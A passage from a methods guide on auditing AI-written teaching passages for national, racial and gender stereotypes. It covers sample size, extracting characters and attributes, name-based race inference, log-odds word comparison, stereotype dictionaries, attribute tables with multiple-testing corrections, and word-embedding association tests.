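| girls and boys | 600 | 8 points |
| two nationalities | 200 | 14 points |
| girls of two nationalities | 100 | 20 points |
| two nationalities in one subject | 40 | 31 points |
| girls of two nationalities in one subject | 20 | 44 points |

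The design would easily detect a gap as large as the one in the hypothetical count of disciplined pupils, 72% against 27%. It would probably miss a nationality gap of 10 points, and it is almost useless for comparing Chinese and German girls in mathematics. The figures assume one planned comparison, and a gap must be larger to be detected after correcting for many comparisons.

Comparing whole vocabularies takes more texts than comparing one attribute, because most words are rare. Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis with 100 to 600 essays, in steps of 100. With 300 essays per label, about 90% of the top 20 words for each label were statistically significant, and with 600 all of them were. They also judged that the themes in the word lists had stabilized by 300.

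These percentages show how many of the listed words passed a significance test, but not whether the same words would turn up in a new sample. To check that, researchers can split each group's texts randomly into two halves, make a top-20 list from each half and count the words that appear on both lists.

The publisher's 200 passages per nationality are too few for a study of vocabulary if the standard is 300 texts. Sending each prompt 30 times would produce 300 passages per nationality and 1,800 in all, and sending it 60 times would produce 600 and 3,600. The standard comes from feedback on essays, which is a different kind of text from a reading passage, so 300 is a starting point and may not be enough.

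Repeating each prompt more times gives a more precise answer about the five subjects in the prompts but no information about any others. With 20 subjects and five repeats of each, the publisher would still have 1,200 passages and could draw a broader conclusion about each nationality, but would learn very little about any one subject. *StereoTales* went further, sending each prompt to each model only once per language and relying on its 36 scenarios for variety.

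### Different wording, language or model

A result from one prompt may depend on its exact wording. Lum and colleagues tested the Llama-2 models with ten wordings of the standard test and ten of each realistic task, for example replacing "child" with "young person". The scores varied more between wordings of the standard test than between wordings of any realistic task. This is another reason to use longer texts, though one wording is still not enough. The publisher could write five versions of the prompt and send each one four times, instead of sending one version 20 times, which would keep the total at 1,200.

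Instructions about fairness can also change the results. *StereoTales* compared a neutral prompt with one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters and one that forbade stereotypical depictions. Forbidding stereotypes tended to produce fewer associations, including fewer harmful ones, while encouraging diversity made little difference. Commercial teaching tools usually add hidden instructions to what a teacher types, so a checker should test the tool itself, since the underlying model may behave differently without them.

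Pooling texts from different languages can hide associations. When the same researchers analysed the stories from all ten languages together, they found 784 associations. When they analysed each language separately, they found 1,469. The two analyses produced 1,580 distinct associations in total, about half of which appeared only when the languages were analysed separately. For instance, the link between living in the countryside and being illiterate appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries.

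The harmful associations in French, Italian and Dutch overlapped considerably. A school with little time might therefore start with one of the three, though none can fully replace the others. Native speakers translated all the *StereoTales* prompts by hand, because automatic translation can change the meaning of a cue so that the prompts no longer match across languages.

Models differ at least as much as languages do. In *StereoTales*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced more than twice as many harmful associations as MiniMax M2.5, which produced the fewest. Models differ even more in vocabulary. In the stories for daughters that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected, Gemma 3 12B used 45.6 agency words per 1,000 tokens and GPT-OSS 20B used 16.9. That gap is far larger than the 8.5% difference between stories for sons and stories for daughters.

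A gap that large between models can create a false difference between groups. Suppose the publisher collects all the Chinese passages on Monday and all the Nigerian ones on Thursday, and the company behind the tool replaces the model on Wednesday. Differences caused by the new model could then look like a national stereotype. Sending the prompts in random order, each in a new conversation, spreads the effect of a model change across all the groups. Recording the exact model version and date with each text lets the publisher spot a change afterwards and repeat the check when the next version arrives.

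## Identifying the characters and the attributes given to them

Before the publisher can compare groups in its 1,200 passages, someone has to turn the passages into a table with one row for each attribute given to a person. Each row should list the person, their group, the attribute and the supporting words from the passage. Mistakes at this stage affect every later count, and some can be mistaken for stereotypes.

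### Which group a person belongs to

A matched prompt names the main character's group, but the text may not repeat it. Rooein and colleagues read 100 of their bedtime stories and found that 91 mentioned the parent's nationality or other stated category in the opening lines. The other nine mostly read like stories for British or American families. A checker should record both the group in the prompt and the group a reader could identify from the text, and compare passages by the group in the prompt. Dropping passages that don't reflect the nationality in the prompt would exaggerate the effect of naming it.

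For minor characters and open-ended prompts, the text is the only evidence of a character's identity. The clearest evidence is a stated label, such as "a Nigerian girl". A location is weaker evidence, since a pupil who visits Lagos may not be Nigerian. Pronouns and words such as "Mrs" or "brother" indicate gender. Shieh and colleagues compared such words with fixed lists, recording "unspecified" when nothing matched and "unsure" when a character matched more than one gender.

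### Counting one name towards several races

A first name is often the only clue to a character's race. One approach is to set a cut-off, such as counting a name as Latino if at least 70% of the people who have it are Latino. Small changes in the cut-off can have large effects. In Florida's voter records, 72.3% of people called Maria describe themselves as Hispanic or Latino, so a 70% cut-off counts all 13,580 struggling students called Maria in Shieh and colleagues' school stories as Latina, while a 75% cut-off counts none of them.

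Shieh and colleagues used fractional counting instead, which divides each character among races in proportion to the answers of real people with the same name:

share of a race = people with the name who gave that race ÷ all people with the name

The count for a race is the sum of these shares over all characters. Each Maria adds 0.723 to the Latino count, so the 13,580 struggling students called Maria add 9,818, and the 364 star students called Maria add 263. The remaining 3,762 and 101 are divided among other groups. The shares don't show the race of any individual character, so the method is suitable only for totals.

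*Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022) makes the case for fractional counting. It tested ways of inferring the race of American scientists from their names and found that cut-offs undercounted Black authors and overcounted White ones. Cut-offs tend to miss Black Americans because many have names that are also common among White Americans.

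Fractional counting has the opposite weakness, because very common names affect every group's total. About 83.1% of the Sarahs in the voter records are White, so fractional counting assigns the other 16.9% of the 10,925 star students called Sarah, about 1,846 students, to other groups. That is more than all the star students called Maria, Juan, Jamal, Amari and Priya combined, so it can hide how rarely those names appear in the stronger role.

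To deal with this, Shieh and colleagues also calculated role ratios using only names above a cut-off, for every cut-off from 1% to 100%, and took the median. Their ratio of 1,308.6 for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's stories is one of these medians. It mainly describes boys with distinctively Latino names, so a Latino boy called John would hardly affect it.

Voter records also have gaps that no counting rule can fix:

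- **Missing groups.** Florida's records have no category for Middle Eastern and North African people, and they combine Pacific Islanders with Asians. Shieh and colleagues filled the gap with Wikipedia biographies, using each person's country as a substitute for race. The figure of 71.2% for Ahmed therefore describes people notable enough for a Wikipedia article, and none of them reported their own race.
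- **Shared names.** In Florida, 67.9% of people called Pierre are Black, perhaps because of the state's large Haitian community, and so are 61.5% of those called Akira. ChatGPT 4 put a Pierre in the weaker role 48 times. Fractional counting treats these characters as mostly Black, even if the stories are about visitors from Paris.
- **Hidden nationalities.** Wei, Hiroshi and Priya all count mainly as Asian, so the method cannot separate Chinese, Japanese and Indian characters. Anyone checking for national stereotypes needs a nationality from the prompt or the text.

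Voter records also show the race people report for themselves, while a learner responds to the race they infer from a name. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* measured how people perceived 600 full names. Even for the most recognisable names, not everyone agreed. About 93% of people thought Thomas Wagner was White, 91% thought Wei Li was Asian, and 89% thought Lakisha Jackson was Black.

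### Giving each trait to the right person

Suppose that one of the publisher's passages about a Nigerian boy contains these lines:

"Chidi was not afraid of the broken pump. While Greta read out the instructions, he took it apart, found the crack and sealed it. Their teacher was patient and organised. 'You are a natural leader,' she told him."

| Words in the passage | Person | Attribute | Result of counting trait words in the whole passage |
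|---|---|---|---|
| not afraid | Chidi | brave | "afraid", unless the program handles negation |
| took it apart, found the crack and sealed it | Chidi | technical skill | nothing |
| patient and organised | the teacher | patient, organised | two traits credited to a passage about a Nigerian boy |
| a natural leader | Chidi | leader, in another character's opinion | "leader" |

Coreference resolution means working out which person a word such as "she" or "him" refers to. Here "she" could be Greta or the teacher, but "him" is clearly Chidi, so the trait belongs to him whoever is speaking. If the last line were "she told her", a careful reader would have to leave open who has the trait.

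Counting words over a whole passage skips the step of identifying the characters and their attributes. Muthukumarana and colleagues counted words this way in their stories for sons and daughters. Their program ignored negated words, which it found by using the sentence's grammar and by looking for a negating word within three tokens. It did not replace a negated word with its opposite, so "not afraid" would not count as courage. A roundabout denial such as "nobody who knew him would have called Chidi lazy" could still be counted as laziness.

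Short word lists also miss many attributes. The career list had only eight entries, which matched 320 times in more than 62,000 stories. Three models' stories had no matches, though some of the characters in them may well have had jobs.

Actions are harder to record than adjectives. *Are Fairy Tales Fair?* (2023) describes a program that lists each fairy-tale character's actions in order, along with the character's gender. This would capture Chidi's repair, but someone would still have to decide whether mending a pump shows technical skill. It helps to write rules for these decisions before reading the passages. For example, a pupil "leads the group" if they assign tasks or make a decision that others follow.

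For each story, Ouyang and colleagues collected settings, cultural references and adjectives describing the main character. These would not include Chidi's repair. Rooein and colleagues also collected personal attributes only for main characters, so both methods would leave out Greta, who only reads the instructions aloud. To find out which children get supporting roles, a checker has to list every character.

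The checker also has to merge labels that mean nearly the same thing. Rooein and colleagues sorted 2,536 different attributes into physical, emotional, mental, moral and other types. These types are too broad to show that Chinese pupils are described as disciplined and Nigerian pupils as resilient. A checker could instead merge close synonyms such as "disciplined", "methodical" and "hard-working", but should choose which words to merge without seeing which groups they described.

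### Instructions for an extractor

Few people have time to read 1,200 passages this closely, so researchers usually have a model do it. A program that lists the people in a text and their attributes is called an extractor. The publisher could give one these instructions:

"List every person in the passage. For each person, give the name, any stated nationality or race, the pronouns, and every trait, ability, role or achievement. Copy the exact words that support each entry. Write 'unknown' if there is no evidence. Do not infer anything from a person's name, nationality, race or gender."

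An ordinary program can then delete any entry whose supporting quotation is not in the passage. Shieh and colleagues similarly removed extracted names and gender words that did not appear in the text. This check does not test whether a real quotation supports the trait, so "finished his homework" could still be listed as evidence of discipline.

Under the instructions for *StereoTales*, a model extracting characters' attributes may infer, for example, that a character who is reading a book is literate, but it may not guess a character's job from their age. If a character loses a job during the story, the model records their employment status at the start. Three models read each story, and the final table uses the answer that at least two of them gave, or "unknown" if all three disagreed.

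Even correct use of "unknown" can distort the results. An English story about an American in Ohio may never mention where the character comes from, while a story about a Mexican immigrant probably will. Immigrants will then make up a larger share of characters with a known origin than of all characters. This may partly explain the 37% share of characters from Latin America in the English stories. *StereoTales* reports no such imbalance in its manual check, but that check covered only 30 stories.

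### Precision, recall and kappa

To find out how well an extractor works, people read a random sample of the texts and compare their own lists with the extractor's. Two figures describe the result:

precision = correct entries ÷ all entries the extractor listed

recall = correct entries ÷ all entries it should have listed

If readers find 50 attributes and the extractor lists 40, of which 34 are correct, precision is 34 ÷ 40 = 85% and recall is 34 ÷ 50 = 68%. An extractor that lists only the most obvious traits can have high precision but low recall.

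The readers may also disagree with each other. Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each accept 80 of an extractor's 100 entries and give the same verdict on 88. If they accepted entries at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.625, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

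Names and gender are fairly easy to extract. Shieh and colleagues tested their extractor, a version of ChatGPT 3.5, on 4,600 stories. At first it found only 80.4% of the gender references, partly because it confused singular and plural "they". After further training on 150 hand-labelled stories, it reached 98.0% precision and 97.0% recall for gender, and 98.1% precision and 99.3% recall for names.

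Traits are harder to identify than characters. Two annotators checked the extractor used by Ouyang and colleagues on 800 stories, 100 in each language, and found that 85.6% of its traits were clearly or partly supported, with an inter-annotator agreement (kappa) of 0.618. About one trait in seven had no support, and the 85.6% figure does not separate clear support from partial support. Ouyang and colleagues do not report recall, so the number of traits the extractor missed is unknown. The annotators also used translation tools for languages they did not know well, which may have hidden some errors.

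Rooein and colleagues compared whole lists of attributes by similarity of meaning, with 100 as the maximum score. Their two annotators' lists scored 84.5 against each other and 75.5 against GPT-4o's. GPT-4o seems to have done reasonably well, but the scores do not measure how many of its entries were wrong.

For *StereoTales*, the researchers checked 17 of the 19 attributes in 30 stories, all in English or French. The extractors agreed with them in 86.5% of cases, answered "unknown" in 8.7% where the researchers had found an answer, and gave a different answer in 4.8%. The extractors always identified gender correctly but got immigration status wrong in 4 of the 30 stories (13%). With so few stories, the true error rate for immigration status could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. *StereoTales* publishes no accuracy figure for extracting geographic origin, on which its results about regions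 depend, and the check did not cover the other eight languages.

### When the extractor has the same stereotypes

An extractor is often a model similar to the one that wrote the texts, so it may link the same traits to the same groups. Rooein and colleagues used GPT-4o to annotate stories, some of which it had written. Ouyang and colleagues used a larger Qwen model to read stories by a smaller one. In *StereoTales*, two of the three extractors were also among the 23 models under test. A majority vote helps only if the extractors make different mistakes, and two of these three came from Google, so they may make the same ones.

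When GPT-4o listed the traits in the tutor-training lesson, it gave the American student "individualism", which the annotators had not listed. The lesson may support that trait, or GPT-4o may have added it because the student was American.

The publisher can test for this by hand. Someone replaces the names, nationalities and other obvious cues in 100 passages with neutral labels such as "Pupil A". A reader who has not seen the originals marks which pupils the text shows to be disciplined. The publisher then compares these marks with the extractor's results for the original passages, separately for each group. The results might look like this:

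| | Chinese pupils (50) | Nigerian pupils (50) |
|---|---|---|
| disciplined, according to the reader | 20 | 20 |
| correctly listed by the extractor | 18 | 15 |
| wrongly listed by the extractor | 9 | 2 |
| precision | 67% | 88% |
| recall | 90% | 75% |
| disciplined, according to the extractor | 27 (54%) | 17 (34%) |

The reader found no difference between the groups, but the extractor's table shows a gap of 20 percentage points. The overall precision of 75% would not reveal this problem, because it averages the two groups.

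A second test needs less reading. The publisher takes the 50 Chinese passages, changes only the names and nationality words to Nigerian ones, and runs the extractor again. Suppose the extractor no longer assigns "disciplined" in 11 passages and newly assigns it in 2. If the names and nationality words made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Since the pupils' behaviour is identical in both versions, those words are probably affecting the extractor.

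An extractor that fails either test may still be usable if it reads the passages with neutral labels and the publisher adds the groups to the table afterwards. Some cues to the group, such as a festival or a dish, will remain, so the publisher should repeat the comparison with the reader's marks.

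## Comparing groups by counting words and attributes

Once the texts are ready, the publisher can compare them by the words that distinguish one group's passages from the others, by the words on a prepared list, or by the attributes in the extractor's table. The first two methods need no extractor, but they don't identify whom a word describes.

### Words that set one group's texts apart

Ranking the differences in word use between two sets of texts is harder than counting the words. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, tried several rankings on US Senate speeches about abortion. When they subtracted one party's percentage for each word from the other's, words like "to" and "the" dominated the lists, because very common words show the largest gaps by chance. Ratios favored rare words instead. Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times Democrats' odds, which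 is informative, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

Two common fixes don't solve the problem. Deleting words such as "the" and "her" in advance removes a word that matters in a debate about abortion, "her". Ignoring words below a minimum count just moves the rarest remaining words to the top of the list.

Monroe and colleagues instead divide the size of each difference by its uncertainty. The odds of a word are its count divided by the count of all other words. If a word appears a times in n₁ words about one group and b times in n₂ words about another, then:

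log-odds ratio = ln [ a ÷ (n₁ − a) ] − ln [ b ÷ (n₂ − b) ]

variance ≈ 1 ÷ a + 1 ÷ b

z = log-odds ratio ÷ √variance

A log-odds ratio of 0 means no difference, and swapping the two groups changes only its sign. Suppose "disciplined" appears 60 times in 10,000 words about Chinese students and 20 times in 10,000 words about Nigerian students. The odds are 60 ÷ 9,940 and 20 ÷ 9,980, and the log-odds ratio is 1.10, so the odds are about three times as high for the Chinese students. The variance is 1 ÷ 60 + 1 ÷ 20 = 0.067, its square root is 0.26, and z is about 4.3. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the odds is 1.8 to 5.0, so "three times" is a rough estimate.

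A z-score depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of text. With ten times as many words and the same rates, the odds would still be three times as high, but z would rise to about 13.5. Odds ratios are therefore better than z-scores for comparing two models.

### What the prior does to rare words

The formula fails when a word never appears for one group, because the ratio becomes infinite. Monroe and colleagues deal with this by adding imaginary words, called the prior, to both groups' texts before comparing them. In an informative Dirichlet prior, these words follow the frequencies in a larger body of text, so "the" gets many imaginary uses and "chess" very few. The calculation adds the word's imaginary uses to a and b, and the total number of imaginary words to n₁ and n₂.

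The table below uses a prior of 10,000 imaginary words, based on the Chinese and Nigerian texts combined:

| Word | Chinese | Nigerian | Imaginary uses | Log-odds ratio, no prior | z, no prior | Log-odds ratio with prior | z with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disciplined | 60 | 20 | 40 | 1.10 | 4.3 | 0.51 | 3.1 |
| the | 600 | 520 | 560 | 0.15 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 1.8 |
| chess | 4 | 0 | 2 | infinite | undefined | 1.10 | 1.3 |

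Without a prior, "chess" would top any ranking by ratio because of four uses, perhaps all in one story. With the prior, its counts become 6 and 2, and z is well below 1.96. The prior also removes "the" but keeps "disciplined". Similarly, in the Senate speeches, "the", "of" and "be" dropped out of the Republicans' top 20, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" entered it.

A rare word can still pass if there is enough text. If "chess" appeared 40 times in 100,000 words about Chinese students and never in 100,000 words about Nigerian students, its z-score would be 4.2 with the same prior.

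The analyst chooses the size of the prior, and that choice can change the result. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), a study of caste and religion, uses the full word counts of all its generated stories as the prior. If the publisher did the same with 10,000 words for each of six nationalities, the prior would be six times as large as either group's text. Assuming "disciplined" were equally common in that larger collection, its z would drop from 3.1 to 1.7, and the word would no longer make the list. A report should therefore state the size of the prior, and a checker should test whether the main words stay on the list with a smaller and a larger one.

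Another problem is that a writer who has used "disciplined" once is likely to use it again in the same passage, while the formula treats every word as an independent draw. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) calls this repetition burstiness and describes a model that allows for it by letting word frequencies vary from one document to the next.

A simpler precaution is to count passages instead of words. In the example, 10,000 words make about 67 passages of 150 words. If the 60 uses about Chinese students came from 20 passages and the 20 uses about Nigerian students came from 10, the comparison would be 30% of passages against 15%, and z would be about 2.1, down from 4.3.

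The word lists for Asian, Black and Latina women in *Marked Personas* came from this method, with the rest of the texts as the prior. Cheng and colleagues also trained a program to guess each group from the descriptions, after removing pronouns and explicit references to race and gender. It was right 96% of the time on GPT-4's descriptions and 92% on GPT-3.5's. Training such a program is a good preliminary test, because if it can't guess the group better than chance, comparing word counts is unlikely to reveal many differences.

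### Choosing the comparison group

Cheng and colleagues chose White people and men as their standards because of markedness, the tendency of speakers to label some groups and leave others unlabelled as the default. American writers, for example, usually mention a person's race only when the person isn't White. This is a sound reason to use White men as the default in a study of American English, but as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have to make this judgment about society before they count anything.

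Using one group as the default for comparison can make a difference seem to belong to the wrong group. Suppose the publisher's model describes 40% of Chinese, German, Indian, Mexican and Nigerian pupils as disciplined, but only 15% of American pupils, with 200 passages for each nationality. If Americans are the default, all five other groups look unusually disciplined, and a report might conclude that the model has five national stereotypes. Comparing each group with all the others combined shows that Americans are the exception, at 15% against 40%. The Chinese figure is 40% against 35%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Since the other five groups are alike, the report needs to explain why the model rarely calls Americans disciplined.

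*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) makes this second kind of comparison on messages that models wrote for different audiences. It compares each of four age groups with the other three combined, so no age group is treated as the norm.

Comparing a group with all the others isn't neutral either, because the result depends on which others are included. If a model describes 70% of pupils as disciplined in each of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean groups, and 30% in each of the German, Nigerian and American groups, the Chinese figure is 70% against an average of 46% for the other five. Without the Japanese and Korean passages, the comparison is 70% against 30%. Adding groups that share a stereotype makes it look weaker for each of them.

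Passages from a prompt that names no nationality are a third possible standard, like the unlabelled feedback that Tan and colleagues used. But these stories may be set in the United States or Britain by default, so they may not be a neutral standard. The safest course is to choose the main comparison before seeing the results, then publish the rate for every group so that readers can make other comparisons.

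### Dictionaries of warmth and competence

A log-odds list can contain "methodical", "diligent" and "hard-working" separately, each too rare to be statistically significant. A dictionary here is a list of words that all indicate the same quality, so their counts can be added together.

Most dictionaries in this field are based on the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology which holds that people judge others mainly on warmth (whether a person is a friend or a foe) and competence (whether they can act on their intentions). Later versions divide warmth into sociability and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness. The concepts of communion and agency are closely related to warmth and competence, respectively.

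Warmth and competence help to describe positive stereotypes, because a group can score high on one and low on the other. When people describe doctors and nurses in their own words, they mention competence more often for doctors and warmth more often for nurses, although both groups get high ratings for both qualities on questionnaires.

*Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, 2021) started with 341 words from earlier research. The list included "thief" but not "robber", and it covered only about 20% of the words that 201 Americans used to describe groups such as "elderly" and "wealthy". The researchers used WordNet, a database of related words, to expand it to more than 14,000 words in 28 dictionaries. The expanded dictionaries covered 84% of the answers in a second survey.

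Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues built and tested separate word lists for agency and communion in *The big two dictionaries* (2019). They found more agency words than communion words in advertisements for jobs mostly done by men, and the reverse in advertisements for jobs mostly done by women.

Because texts differ in length, researchers report a rate:

rate per 1,000 words = 1,000 × matching words ÷ all words

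The publisher's 200 passages for each nationality total about 30,000 words. If 960 of the words about Nigerian pupils and 1,080 of those about German pupils are on the agency list, the rates are 32 and 36 per 1,000, and the German rate is 12.5% higher. A 150-word passage would then contain an average of 4.8 agency words for Nigerian pupils and 5.4 for German pupils.

Rates for different categories are not comparable, because the dictionaries differ in size. Nicolas and colleagues' morality dictionary has 2,523 words and their ability dictionary has 999, so a text has more chances to match the first. Of the morality words, 1,865 describe low morality, such as "insincere", and only 477 describe high morality. Muthukumarana and colleagues counted the two groups separately and found that bedtime stories for sons used high-morality words 1.7% more often than stories for daughters, and low-morality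 words 19% more often. Merging them into one "morality" rate would make little sense. The low-morality words may also describe a villain or a temptation in the plot rather than the hero's character.

### "Cold" mornings and "kind" neighbours

A program that matches words to a dictionary ignores their meaning in context. Consider this invented passage:

"On a cold morning, Lars tried a new kind of glue. When it held, he gave the rest to a kind neighbour."

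A dictionary that counts "cold" as unfriendly and "kind" as warm will produce false matches when "cold" describes the weather, "kind" means "type", or the word describes someone outside the group being studied. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, examined this weakness in studies that measured happiness on social media by counting words, where words used in a different sense produced false signals.

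Such errors matter more when they affect some groups more than others, which can happen because weather and scenery vary by country. Suppose passages about Norwegian and Nigerian pupils both contain 4 words per 1,000 that actually describe unfriendliness. If "cold" also appears 90 times in 30,000 words about Norwegian pupils, always for the weather, the dictionary count for Norwegian pupils rises to 7 per 1,000, 75% higher than the count for Nigerian pupils.

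Nicolas and colleagues selected the relevant meanings of words like "warm", which can also refer to temperature, before expanding their list. That keeps words like "heated" from entering the dictionary through the wrong meaning, but a counting program can still match "warm bread". Their coverage figure also comes from one-word descriptions of groups, which are much easier to classify than stories. Before trusting a rate, a checker should find the ten or so words that produce the most matches, read 50 random examples of each, and drop the words that usually mean something else.

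Counting words from a dictionary also misses any stereotype that its compilers did not list. Cheng and colleagues checked model-written self-descriptions against a published list of American stereotypes about Black people. GPT-3.5's descriptions of White people contained *more* words from the list than its descriptions of Black people did, largely because the model called White people "tall" and "athletic". Hostile words on the list, such as "violent" and "lazy", did not appear. The dictionary result alone would have suggested that GPT-3.5 did not stereotype Black people, but the log-odds method found language of strength and resilience that the list lacked.

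### Tables of attributes

The extractor's table avoids most of these confusions, because each row links an attribute to a person. The publisher can turn it into a contingency table, which counts the passages for every combination of group and attribute. In this invented example, some of the 1,200 passages put the main character in a village:

| | Village | Elsewhere | Share in a village |
|---|---|---|---|
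| Nigerian pupils | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| pupils of the other five nationalities | 60 | 940 | 6% |
| all pupils | 120 | 1,080 | 10% |

Lift measures how far a group departs from the whole collection:

lift = share of the group with the attribute ÷ share of all texts with the attribute

Here the lift is 30% ÷ 10% = 3, meaning that Nigerian pupils in these passages live in villages three times as often as the average pupil. They do so five times as often as the other pupils (30% against 6%). The second ratio is higher because the average includes the Nigerian passages, which raise it.

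Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if group and attribute were unrelated. In a small pilot with ten Nigerian and ten German passages, five might be set in villages, all of them Nigerian. There are 15,504 ways to choose five passages from 20, and 252 of them include only Nigerian ones. The probability is therefore 252 ÷ 15,504, or 1.6%. For large tables, a computer estimates the probability by shuffling the attributes among the passages thousands of times.

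*StereoTales* applies such tests at two levels. The first tests whether two characteristics, such as region of origin and profession, are associated at all. The association must be significant on a Fisher test and have a large enough Cramér's V, a measure of strength that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If a pair meets both criteria, the researchers then test single combinations, such as sub-Saharan African and agriculture. They keep a combination if it is significantly more frequent than expected and has a lift of at least 2.

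The double filter removes weak patterns, but it also removes some that a publisher would want to know about. If the other five nationalities have 12 village passages each, Cramér's V for the village example is about 0.29. *StereoTales* sets a threshold of 0.3 for tables with only two outcomes, so it would drop the whole table despite the lift of 3. The list of 1,580 associations therefore contains only strong ones, and a stereotype missing from it may still be present in the stories.

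Lift also has a maximum, because no group can have an attribute in more than 100% of its texts. An attribute found in 60% of all texts can't have a lift above 1.67. In the hypothetical count of 100 stories at the start, 72% of Chinese pupils were portrayed as disciplined, compared with 38% of pupils overall, which is a lift of 1.89. A cut-off of 2 would exclude this attribute but include resilient Nigerians (2.06) and Americans who lead the group (2.07), although the gaps in percentages are about equally large. For two groups of equal size, such as girls and boys, lift can reach 2 only if one group never has the attribute. A plain difference in percentages is better for common attributes and for comparisons of two groups.

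Even a strong association may have an indirect cause. Suppose the model describes half of all village pupils as practical, whatever their nationality, and 10% of all other pupils. It could then describe Nigerian pupils as practical in 22% of their passages and pupils of other nationalities in 12%, only because more of the Nigerian passages are set in villages. Splitting the table by setting would make the gap disappear. It would also show an editor that varying the settings would do more good than deleting the word "practical". *StereoTales* examines characteristics only in pairs and so cannot separate such causes, a limit its researchers acknowledge.

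### A thousand tests

Six nationalities and 170 attributes make 1,020 combinations to test. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of these tests will produce false alarms even if the model treats every group identically. Some of the "significant" results will match familiar stereotypes, and a checker can easily invent an explanation for them.

False alarms remain a problem when some of the differences are real. If 100 of the 1,000 combinations differ and the tests detect 80 of them, about 45 of the other 900 will also be significant by chance, so more than a third of the 125 findings will be false.

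One correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so that even one false alarm is unlikely. Another, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5%. It ranks the probabilities (p-values) from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1 ÷ m, the second with 0.05 × 2 ÷ m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The last result with a p-value at or below its threshold counts as a finding, as does every result before it.

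The Benjamini–Yekutieli method is a stricter version that is valid however the tests depend on one another. *StereoTales* uses it for single combinations, which are dependent because a character who works in agriculture isn't working in medicine.

Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.045, 0.20, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.88:

| Method | Findings | Largest p-value accepted |
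|---|---|---|
| no correction | 6 | 0.045 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4 | 0.019 |
| Bonferroni | 2 | 0.004 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 1 | 0.001 |

For a first search, Benjamini–Hochberg is usually a reasonable choice, because the publisher can confirm the findings on a new set of passages. Any correction has to count every test that was run, including those that found nothing. If the publisher tests 170 attributes but corrects for only the 12 most interesting, the correction no longer limits false positives as intended.

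Word lists raise the same issue because each word is tested separately. Cheng and colleagues used the 1.96 threshold without a further correction. If the z-scores followed a standard normal distribution, about 50 words in a vocabulary of 2,000 would pass it in one direction by chance. The words at the top of such a list are unlikely to be there by chance, but those just above the threshold could easily be. Tan and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only words that occurred at least 30 times and were significant for more than one model.

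### Significant but small

Correcting for many tests does not filter out real differences that are too small to matter. In the bedtime stories for sons and daughters, words for high morality appear 31.2 and 30.7 times per 1,000 words, respectively. This 1.7% difference is statistically significant even after correction because it rests on more than 62,000 stories, but it amounts to one extra word in about a dozen stories, too few for a child to notice.

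Percentages can also make a small difference look large. Career words were 112% more frequent in the stories for sons, which was the largest relative difference in the study and also statistically significant. But the rates were 0.037 and 0.017 per 1,000 words, a difference of one career word in every 50,000 words.

The publisher's report should therefore give each group's counts and rate first, then the ratio or difference with its margin of error, and the p-value last. An editor learns far more from "The model put 60 of 200 Nigerian pupils in a village, and 60 of 1,000 others" than from "p < 0.001".

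## Comparing groups with word embeddings

Word counts treat "disciplined" and "methodical" as unrelated unless someone puts both words on the same list. Word embeddings reduce the need for such lists because they assign similar numbers to words with similar meanings. Peng and colleagues used them to give each AI-written lesson a single bias score. Such a score is simple to calculate, but it is much less clear what it measures.

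### Words as lists of numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or passage. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, has 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million words and symbols, computed from 840 billion tokens of web text.

Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by treating them as arrows and measuring how nearly they point the same way:

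cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Suppose each word had only two numbers, with "disciplined" at (3, 1), "methodical" at (2, 1) and "festival" at (−1, 3). The similarity of "disciplined" and "methodical" is 7 ÷ (3.16 × 2.24) = 0.99, and that of "disciplined" and "festival" is 0.

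A similarity score between two words is hard to interpret on its own. For example, it is unclear whether a score of 0.35 between "Chinese" and "disciplined" is high. Embedding tests therefore compare similarity scores with one another.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the best-known test, WEAT, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, which *Science* published in revised form in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, a word-sorting task that psychologists use on people. WEAT uses two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, which stand for two groups, and two sets of attribute words, A and B.

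The first step gives every target word w an association score:

s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

In this invented case, A contains words about discipline and B contains words about creativity:

| Target word | Similarity to discipline words | Similarity to creativity words | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
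| Beijing | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Nigerian | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Lagos | 0.28 | 0.30 | −0.02 |

The second step turns the scores into an effect size:

effect size = (average score in X − average score in Y) ÷ standard deviation of all the scores

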